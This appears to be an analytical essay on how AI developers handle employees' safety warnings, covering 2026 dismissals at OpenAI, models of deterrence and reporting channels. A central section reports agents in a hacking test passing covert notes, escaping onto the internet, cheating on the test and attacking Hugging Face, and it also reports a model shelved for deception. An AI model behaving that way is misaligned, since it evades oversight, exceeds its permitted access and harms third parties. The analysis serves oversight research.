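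Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also posted on X about what the company had told them. The table gives their side.

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | This was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
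| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and his managers knew about the work |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing. He also says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three deny giving The Information, a technology publication, the material for an article about a new model that was harder to monitor. They argue that the leak harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models.

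OpenAI said in a public statement that it fired the three researchers after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

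Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company may have been especially worried about secrets, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

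On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the three people's personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy. Once the messages are gone, both sides have less evidence of whether the three shared anything improper.

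The lawmakers asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and they wanted answers by 13 November.

Koch and two co-authors (2026) attack OpenAI's account in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The writers, who include advocates for AI whistleblowers, point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord whose commitments included working with an independent evaluator. They see a contradiction between promising to share information with evaluators and dismissing people for sharing it.

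The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it does not settle the matter. A company can welcome evaluators through an agreed channel and still forbid employees to send them model designs privately. OpenAI may also have begun its investigation long before the accord. However, it has published much less detail than the people it dismissed. Privacy and trade secrets could explain that, but outsiders still have little way to check its claims.

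Both explanations could be partly true. An employee might break a rule that many colleagues also break, and the company might enforce it only against her because it considers her a nuisance. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated people who did the same things without criticising the company. For example, its account would look stronger if it had dismissed a product manager for similar chats with an outsider, and weaker if it had only warned him.

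The reason for another dismissal is also disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress that cites The Wall Street Journal. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the accusation.

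In June 2026, an engineer sued his former employer, Elon Musk's company xAI, in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He still has to prove these allegations.

In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says he had written a memo criticising the company's security and had refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign. The blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* summarises his account but cautions that it is only one side. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

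These cases involve different people, different alleged conduct and at least two employers, so the same explanation need not be right in all of them. An employee who has raised concerns can also commit misconduct, and an employer can retaliate against an employee who has broken a rule.

### How one dismissal can silence colleagues

Employees who remain at a company have to decide what a dismissal implies about their own safety, usually without seeing the evidence. Suppose that before the dismissal they think there is a 20 percent chance that the company has a policy of punishing critics. Under such a policy, a particular critic has a 10 percent chance of losing her job. Without it, she has a 2 percent chance of losing it for some other reason. If the company dismisses her, the chance that it has the policy becomes

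(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.56

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how one ambiguous event can change people's behaviour. Their belief rises from 20 to 56 percent even if the company had a good reason to dismiss her, because they don't know what it was.

If the policy exists, reporting would raise the evaluator's chance of dismissal by 8 percentage points, from 2 to 10 percent. Because she is unsure whether it exists, she puts the extra risk at 1.6 percentage points before her colleague's dismissal and 4.4 points afterwards. With her original figures, reporting is worth $50,000 to her, while the effort and risk together come to $21,000 before the dismissal and about $49,400 after it, so she would still report, but by a narrow margin.

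If the company dismissed a second critic in an unrelated case, her confidence that the policy exists would rise to 86 percent. Her effort and risk would then come to about $74,000, and she would stay silent. The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang seem to have come from the same decision, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence. Someone who also remembers the January dismissal may reasonably count it separately.

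The company's explanation for dismissing an employee should reassure her colleagues only if it would be harder to give under a policy of punishing critics. A company with such a policy would also say that its critics had broken rules, so that statement alone should change few minds. Detailed, independently checked evidence would do more. If it showed that the company would have dismissed the employee whether or not she was a critic, her colleagues' estimate of the chance that the policy exists would return to 20 percent.

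Employees can also overreact to a critic's dismissal. The calculation applies to one critic whom colleagues had in mind beforehand, but in a large company they might notice the dismissal of any critic. If there are 100 critics, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will lose her job even if the company has no policy of punishing them. Hearing of such a dismissal should therefore raise colleagues' estimate of the chance that the policy exists only from 20 to 22 percent. Outspoken employees are not rare at OpenAI, where Korbak and colleagues count 394 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". But few employees are likely to make this correction when they worked next to the person who lost her job.

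Unclear rules can also deter employees from sharing information that the company would allow them to share. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct had become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Suppose OpenAI objects only to employees sharing model designs. A cautious evaluator who does not know this may stop answering METR's questions about test logs. OpenAI would then lose useful contact with outsiders that it never meant to forbid.

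Wang told her former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why". The three believe that the dismissals and the rumours that followed have made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear from former colleagues, but they have an interest in the claim, and a survey of remaining staff would be better evidence. Some people still spoke to Mills, whose story about employees' fears of unreleased models appeared in late November, almost two months after the dismissals. Some of them may have gone to a journalist because they no longer felt safe raising the matter at work.

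### What an employee can gain

Speaking up can also help a career. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that made him one of the best-known commentators on AI risk. Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays and started an investment fund. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company's attention to safety. Anthropic hired him the same month.

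Employers outside the main developers also value people who find faults. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A record of raising uncomfortable findings may be an advantage at such organisations. It may also help at a developer that wants a reputation for safety, at least when the findings concern a rival's models.

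In the evaluator's inequality, these benefits belong in R, the reward for reporting. In the earlier example, the effort and risk of going to a regulator would exceed the report's value to her by $155,000. If reporting gave her a one-in-ten chance of a better career outside, that career would have to be worth more than $1.55 million to her to make up the difference. This seems possible for a well-known researcher, who could turn public attention into a new job or an audience, but less likely for a junior evaluator whose main evidence is a few confidential log files.

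People who prospered after speaking up are also easier to find than those who did not. A researcher who spoke up, lost her job and took ordinary software work would rarely appear in the news. Kokotajlo and Leike were already experts in subjects that interested the public, and both left OpenAI before making their best-known criticisms. Employees who see such careers may conclude that speaking up helps their careers most if they resign first.

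If the evaluator shows her team lead the altered logs and he quietly reruns the test, she may have prevented a dangerous release, but no outside employer will hear of it. Any reward must come from colleagues who know what she found. Her team lead may recommend her for promotion if he values candour, but if he has promised the executives that the model will be ready in a week, he may remember mainly that she made him break his promise.

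## Do warnings inside AI developers reach the people who can act?

A warning can fail even if nobody punishes the person who gives it, because it may never reach anyone with the authority to act. The best-documented example at an AI developer is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own. The company meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet, but they left notes for one another in an internal software store and got online through it. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Some employees had noticed this kind of activity more than six weeks earlier.

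### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. The "board" is the collection of notes the agents left for one another.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents got online during training | A team saw an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access |
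| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigated a crash of the software store | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents built a new board and got online again | Staff did not realise that agents had escaped again |
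| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Staff still did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff traced this to a hacking test, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers |

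It probably mattered that the leaders did not know about the board on 5 July. Their staff removed the credentials that the agents had misused and rebuilt the software store. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but nobody had designed it to stop the agents from communicating, and the agents had a new board within days. If the leaders had known about the first board, they might have kept the tests switched off for longer.

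OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, later wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account it wrote that they "should have".

The events of May and June were also different kinds of failure. In May, a team had information that its leaders still lacked five weeks later. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told a manager who did not pass it on. In June, the people on call investigated the warning, learned about the board and made a decision that was wrong in hindsight. They or their managers could still have told the leaders about the board before the crash in July.

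### Why the news may have stopped

The employees who saw the board may have thought it was unimportant. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the board and the internet access meant for its ability to contain its models. The June alert came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack software, so responders may not have been surprised to find them hacking. Models also often cheat on tests, usually by taking simple shortcuts. But the agents were not supposed to have internet access at all, and by 27 June responders knew that the agents were using the software store to move through the network, so it is harder to see why this looked harmless.

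Each group may also have judged its own evidence sensibly. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the agents are seriously out of control, and would stop the test at 25 percent. Suppose also that each sighting is five times as likely if the agents are out of control as if they are not. One sighting raises the chance to 9 percent, and two independent sightings raise it to 34 percent. Three groups with one sighting each would all let the test continue, while someone who had heard from any two of them would stop it. Employees should therefore pass on a sighting at a much lower level of concern than they would need to stop a test.

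Another possibility is that employees did not know whom to tell. OpenAI wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A note from one agent to another could be a matter for alignment researchers, security staff or the engineers who maintain the software store. By contrast, staff knew what to do when they found a flaw in the store itself on 5 July. They took the store offline that day and told its manufacturer the next.

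OpenAI already had a plan for AI safety incidents, but after the attack it began adding rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. It also introduced automated alerts. These changes suggest the old rules were unclear, but a company under public scrutiny has reason to fix every weakness it finds, including those that did not cause the incident. Several people had seen the board, so each may also have expected someone else to report it, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

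Pressure to release models may have played a part. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives about weak monitoring. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time, and they added no security measures, according to a New York Times story that Business Standard reprinted. An employee who heard about that reply could reasonably have expected another warning to achieve little, so D in the evaluator's inequality would have been low.

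But the emails and the sightings of the board were separate warnings, and nobody has shown that the people who saw the board were thinking about a release date. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The tests also included a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

The emails did reach people who could act, and the warnings in them seem to have been right. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on the tests that led to the attack. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A guarantee against retaliation would not have helped the two employees, because they had already spoken up.

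Outsiders describe a similar problem. Independent security researchers told the Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Because they did not work for OpenAI, fear of being fired cannot explain why their warnings had little effect. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously, has internal channels for them and promptly acts on flaws that researchers report, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese-language summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

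There is little direct evidence that the employees who saw the board feared for their careers. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October, wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had little reason to flatter OpenAI, though describing it as previously open makes their dismissals look worse. The dismissals also came too late to have frightened anyone in May or June.

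Still, three members of the safety staff may not know how an on-call engineer felt. The June alert came on a Saturday, when she may have had few senior colleagues to consult. If she stopped a test unnecessarily, colleagues who lost their results could blame her, whereas if she let a risky test continue, probably nothing would happen and nobody would ask about it. That would give her a career reason to let the test run, even if no manager had ever punished anyone for a report.

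Published accounts do not establish which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be. WIRED reported that it was unclear why the staff who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives. When the magazine asked, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

The independent investigation does not answer the question either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside its remit. The investigators also disclosed an incentive of their own. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

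The best evidence would be what the employees wrote at the time. If the team that saw the board in May joked about it, they probably thought it was harmless. If they asked one another which channel to use, the rules were probably at fault. Messages about a deadline or an angry manager would suggest pressure at work. Such messages may become public, since WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack, and that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

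### Allegations about OpenAI's culture

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state still has to prove these claims.

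Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If employees missed the signs, the company needs better monitoring and training, but better monitoring would not have helped if executives understood the signs and continued anyway.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before the attack, staff may have grown used to them. An engineer who has seen twenty escapes end harmlessly probably won't alert an executive to the next one. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, it is hard for outsiders to check how many happened before the attack or how staff handled them.

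David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts that he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures are growing as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

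Robinson wants safety standards closer to those of the nuclear industry, according to 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). He objects mainly to how OpenAI makes decisions, rather than to employees hiding what they find. If he is right, escalating problems faster would have a limited effect on its own, because executives would hear about each failure sooner but still treat failures as a normal part of progress.

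### A bad result that stopped a release

Safety concerns led OpenAI in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

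This result had two advantages over the sightings of the board. OpenAI had planned the tests, so executives knew to expect a result and could ask for it. Silence would have made them suspicious, as in Milgrom's model of disclosure. By contrast, no executive was expecting a report on whether agents were leaving each other notes. OpenAI also had a standard for judging the model. An employee who reports that a model has failed a test does not have to persuade anyone that the problem is serious, or risk her reputation on a personal judgement.

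The timing probably helped too. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, so an executive who released a model with a record of deception could expect severe blame if it caused harm. Career incentives usually favour releasing on schedule, but in this case they may have favoured a delay.

OpenAI's treatment of the research model shows how much a company's response can depend on the circumstances. In June, on-call staff knew about the board and let the test continue. On 25 July, after the agents had harmed another company and the attack was widely known in the industry, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of it. The company had publicly admitted responsibility four days earlier. By late August it had also paused some training of models it intended to release and was delaying its upcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks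 before Hugging Face breach*.

One shelved model is not enough to show that bad test results usually reach executives at OpenAI. If an evaluator had softened a result before anyone senior saw it, the company would have released the model and outsiders would not have heard about the result. OpenAI also had reason to publicise its restraint while regulators were investigating it. The case does suggest that a bad result can stop a release when the company has asked for the test, set a standard and given someone the authority to enforce it.

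### Worry that everyone knows about

Mills reported for Axios that by November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether their companies should keep future models for internal use only.

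Executives evidently knew about this concern. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. So employees at these companies discuss their fears with one another, and fear of retaliation has not silenced them all. It is less clear how common the fears are, because Mills spoke to people willing to talk to a journalist and did not run a survey.

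Talking about danger in general is also different from reporting a specific safety problem. An executive could know that half the staff are worried about losing control of a model without knowing that one team has seen its agents get online. Widespread worry might make it easier for that team to speak up, since colleagues would be less likely to think them alarmist. But an executive who hears ten general warnings a week may give less attention to the one that comes with evidence.

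### What employees know about reporting channels

There is little systematic evidence on whether employees of AI developers know how to report a problem or trust the people who would receive the report. The interviews behind *Call on AI Companies* and the study by Wilson and colleagues suggest that many do not. But people who agree to discuss whistleblowing may be unusually dissatisfied, and such interviews cannot show what share of employees feel the same way.

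The survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has promised to report on could help fill the gap. In June 2026 it was open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. Its questions cover what employees know about raising concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it.

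AIWI has to protect respondents' identities while checking that they work at these companies. Employees can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To detect impostors, AIWI recruits through particular routes, asks about details that only insiders would know and looks for inconsistent answers. It promises not to collect metadata, meaning information about how and when someone uses the survey, but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the questions. There may be a harmless explanation, but the contradiction might deter employees who are already nervous about speaking up.

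The employees who answer the survey may also differ from those who do not. Suppose 30 percent of employees distrust their company's reporting system. If 10 percent of them answer, compared with 4 percent of their colleagues, the share who distrust the system will appear to be 52 percent. If only 2 percent of them answer because the rest are afraid to, it will appear to be 18 percent. AIWI could therefore greatly overstate or understate the problem even if everyone answers honestly, and a larger sample would not remove the error.

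Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. Employees who already follow a whistleblowing group probably think about reporting more than their colleagues, so they may know more about the channels and be more critical of them. Staff who have never needed to report anything may not bother to answer. People on visas or close to a vesting date may decide that even an anonymous survey is too risky.

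AIWI could partly check for this by asking about something it can compare with outside records. For example, about 3.3 percent of OpenAI's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". Suppose a third of the OpenAI employees who answered the survey said they had signed it, and 60 percent of these signatories distrusted the reporting system, compared with 20 percent of the others. Overall, 33 percent of respondents would distrust the system, but weighting signatories by their true share of the workforce would reduce that figure to 21 percent. This would correct for the survey attracting too many signatories, but not for other differences between the people who answered and those who did not.

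AIWI would also learn more by asking employees questions with right and wrong answers. An employee may say she understands the reporting system because she remembers an email about it. If AIWI asked her which team receives a report about an AI agent that has gained internet access, her answer would show whether she could use the system. Someone would have to check the answers against each company's rules, and there may not have been a clear answer to this question at OpenAI in May 2026.

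A developer could reach more people by surveying its whole staff, much as Boeing surveyed its safety representatives in 2016. But employees who do not trust their company enough to report a safety problem may not answer its survey honestly either.

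## Do anonymous channels bring more problems to light?

Many companies respond to employees' distrust by letting them report problems anonymously. Anonymity should lower p, the chance of a penalty in the evaluator's inequality, but only if the people who might punish her cannot work out who wrote the report.

### Why a hidden name may not hide a person

Suppose the evaluator is one of six people under the same team lead, and she describes the altered logs through an anonymous hotline. If the team lead reads the report and suspects all six equally, he puts the chance that she wrote it at 17 percent. But the report quotes the raw records, and the company keeps a list of who opens them. If only she and one colleague opened them, the chance rises to 50 percent. If she also asked about the missing lines at Monday's meeting, he could probably identify her without the list. She could leave out the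 quotations, but then the investigators would have less evidence, and D would fall.

The company can also give her away by acting on the report, even if the team lead never sees it. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone will report a problem with this release. Compliance staff ask for the raw records after every report, but otherwise for only 1 percent of releases. When they ask for his, the chance that someone has reported a problem becomes

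0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84

Anonymity had disappointing results in two studies by Kaplan and colleagues, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) cite in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In one, people were no more willing to report misconduct through an anonymous channel than through a non-anonymous one. In the other, an outside hotline with stronger safeguards did no better than an internal one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel think formal anonymity offers little protection when few people know about the misconduct, as when only one police officer sees another break the rules on patrol. This may explain the results, but the studies asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they do when something is at stake.

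It may matter more whether the employer knows about the report. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, while internal reporters made up 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, internal reporters would be about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. The true ratio could be quite different. It is unsurprising that internal reporters would face more retaliation, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

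Even learning how to report a problem can bring an employee to a manager's attention. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their policies, cites a former insider who said that managers automatically found out which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

### Hiding the company's reaction

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how a company can protect an employee when it is obvious who made a report. In its model, a manager decides whether to misbehave, and one employee sees what he does. She tells the company whether he misbehaved, and the company decides whether to investigate. The manager cannot see her message, but he can see an investigation, so he can threaten in advance to punish her if one begins.

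If the company investigates only after complaints, a manager gives up almost nothing by threatening to retaliate against an employee who complains. The employee stays silent, so no investigation begins and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The company receives no complaints and cannot tell whether the manager is honest or employees are afraid to report him.

The remedy is to investigate some managers whom nobody has accused. A manager who silenced his employee will sometimes be investigated anyway and have to punish her even though she kept quiet. The model assumes that he keeps his word and that punishing her harms him too.

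With the payoffs in the 2014 draft, a manager gains 5 by misbehaving and loses 10 if the company investigates him. Suppose the company investigates half of the managers whom employees accuse. If it also investigates 1 percent of the managers no one accuses, a manager who silences his employee expects to lose only 0.9 from investigations and retaliation, so he still gains by misbehaving. If it investigates 5.2 percent of them, he expects to lose 5, as much as he gains. He would also expect to lose 5 if he let her complain, so he has no reason to misbehave.

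If the company investigated every complaint, it would also have to investigate about 5.4 percent of the managers nobody had accused. The share rises slightly because an investigation would then be a clearer sign that the employee had complained, so a milder threat could silence her. The best policy in the model therefore leaves some complaints uninvestigated. A developer could hardly ignore half of its safety reports, but with these payoffs it could follow up all of them by adding only slightly more random checks.

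Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a company first do enough random checks to get people to complain, and then increase random checks and investigations of complaints in proportion. This would also help the company tell whether it gets few reports because there are few problems or because people are afraid to report them. Suppose a company doubles both rates and the share of managers accused falls from 12 to 8 percent. In the model, the share who misbehave must have fallen by at least 4 percentage points.

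Random checks have drawbacks. They take up honest managers' time, and they also protect employees who make false accusations out of spite. They should be less of a burden at an AI developer than in a police force, because rechecking a test is useful whether or not anyone has complained. If compliance staff pulled the raw records for a fifth of all releases, the team lead would put the chance that someone had reported him at 21 percent instead of 84, and the staff could still act on the evaluator's report the same day. They would have to ask for the complete records, because if they went straight to the altered lines, he would know that someone had told them where to look.

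### Garbled answers

Noise can also protect what employees tell a survey. Garbling means adding deliberate random noise to recorded answers so that no single record proves what a person said. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 employees whether they know of a safety problem that they have not reported, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, answer "yes". A computer leaves these answers alone but switches 20 percent of the other 950 to "yes". The number of recorded "yes" answers is then

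50 + 0.20 × 950 = 240

A manager who gets hold of one employee's "yes" can conclude only that there is a 21 percent chance (50 out of 240) that she meant it. The company cannot tell either, but because it knows the switching rate, it can work out the true share from the 24 percent it recorded:

(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.05

Having a computer switch the answers matters because employees can't skip that step. In an older method, proposed by Warner in 1965, each person privately rolls a die and answers "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. A nervous employee can ignore the die and answer "no". If everyone ignores the die, anyone who answers "yes" stands out again.

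Garbling makes small groups hard to study. Among 1,000 employees, the random switching would typically throw the estimate of 5 percent off by about 1.5 percentage points, but in a department of 100 the error would be about 5 points. The company can shrink the error by fixing in advance how many answers the computer will set to "yes", whatever the employees say. For 1,000 people, this cuts the error to about 0.3 points, but it weakens the protection. Someone who knows that the computer preset two answers in a team of ten, and sees three "yes" answers recorded, can tell that at least one person meant it.

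### An experiment in two clothing factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked each whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

The researchers randomly assigned some workers to ordinary direct questions and others to garbled ones, in which the system switched a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained the switching to the workers beforehand. The researchers also randomly varied whether interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and whether they asked the questions that would identify the worker's team and supervisor.

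The table shows the results after correcting for the switched answers. The first column covers workers who were asked direct questions and the usual identifying questions, with no extra chat.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Rise due to garbling | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

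Neither leaving out the identifying questions nor building trust had a clear effect. Without the identifying questions, reports of physical harassment rose by about 3 points, which could be chance, and the other two reporting rates barely changed. In this experiment, being able to deny an answer increased reporting more than removing identifying details, which is closer to what an ordinary anonymous survey offers.

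The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so the researchers checked whether confusion could explain the result. About 9 percent of those with garbled questions misunderstood at least one part of the method. Even when the researchers counted all of them as answering "no", garbling raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. Interviewers also asked everyone another sensitive question directly, and the two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that workers were responding to the garbling itself rather than to a generally reassuring script.

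Nobody could check whether the additional complaints were true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers rarely invent harassment, which seems reasonable given the stigma, but a similar assumption might be less reliable in a dispute between rival research teams. A well-paid AI researcher also has different fears from a factory worker, so the effect may not be the same size at an AI developer.

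A developer could still use garbling to find out how many employees know of unreported problems or fear retaliation, but it would be much less useful for reporting a single urgent fault. In a team of six where nobody knows of any problem, random switching would still produce at least one "yes" 74 percent of the time, so executives could not tell which team to question. They also could not learn from a "yes" which log to check. If the evaluator adds that detail, her answer can no longer pass as a random "yes". Random checks would protect her better when reporting a fault like this, because the company can use all her evidence and disguise only its reaction.

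### Waiting for a second complaint

Some employees would report a problem if they knew they were not alone. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting employees leave a complaint with a third party, which would keep it sealed until someone else made a matching one. The third party would then release both, so that neither person had to go first.

An escrow releases a complaint only if there is a second one. In the Bangladeshi factories, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that when one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 percent chance that a teammate did too. The figure was 14 percent for physical harassment and 17 percent for threats. An escrow would therefore have kept most of the complaints sealed. The researchers had garbled answers from only about seven workers per team, so they probably missed some matches, but most complaints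 would stay sealed even if the true rate were double.

The evaluator has the same problem if she is the only person who opened the raw records. An escrow might have done better before the attack on Hugging Face, when separate groups at OpenAI saw signs that agents were leaving each other notes. But someone would have had to recognise that a sighting in late May and a network alert on 27 June concerned the same problem, and the first report would have stayed sealed for a month. Releasing every complaint after a few days, matched or not, would limit the delay, but it would also remove the promise that makes a frightened employee willing to use the escrow.

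### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation relies on a trusted outsider instead. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

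The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that pilots would be more open with someone who could not take away their licences. NASA has run the programme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots' reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous. A pilot gives her name so that NASA's analysts can phone her with questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies her and keep the rest. If she reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

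For the evaluator, a system like this could lower p without lowering D much, since experts could ask her about the logs before removing her name. She would be harder to disguise than a flight crew, though. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, and many crews could have written a report about a confusing approach to a busy airport. If only a few companies train frontier models, a report about a model that deletes lines from its logs could identify the team even without names.

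NASA can warn the industry about a hazard, but it cannot ground an aircraft. An AI version of its reporting system would be good at spotting weaknesses that several developers share. To stop a release planned for the following week, it would need a way to quickly reach someone with the authority to stop it. Employers would also need to agree not to punish people who report, because employees at AI developers usually have more to fear from their company than from a regulator.

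### Do companies with more reports get into less trouble?

The largest study of internal hotlines, Stubben and Welch (2020), covers nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. It used records from NAVEX, a company that sells such hotlines. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This fits Edmondson's explanation of why better-led hospital units recorded more errors.

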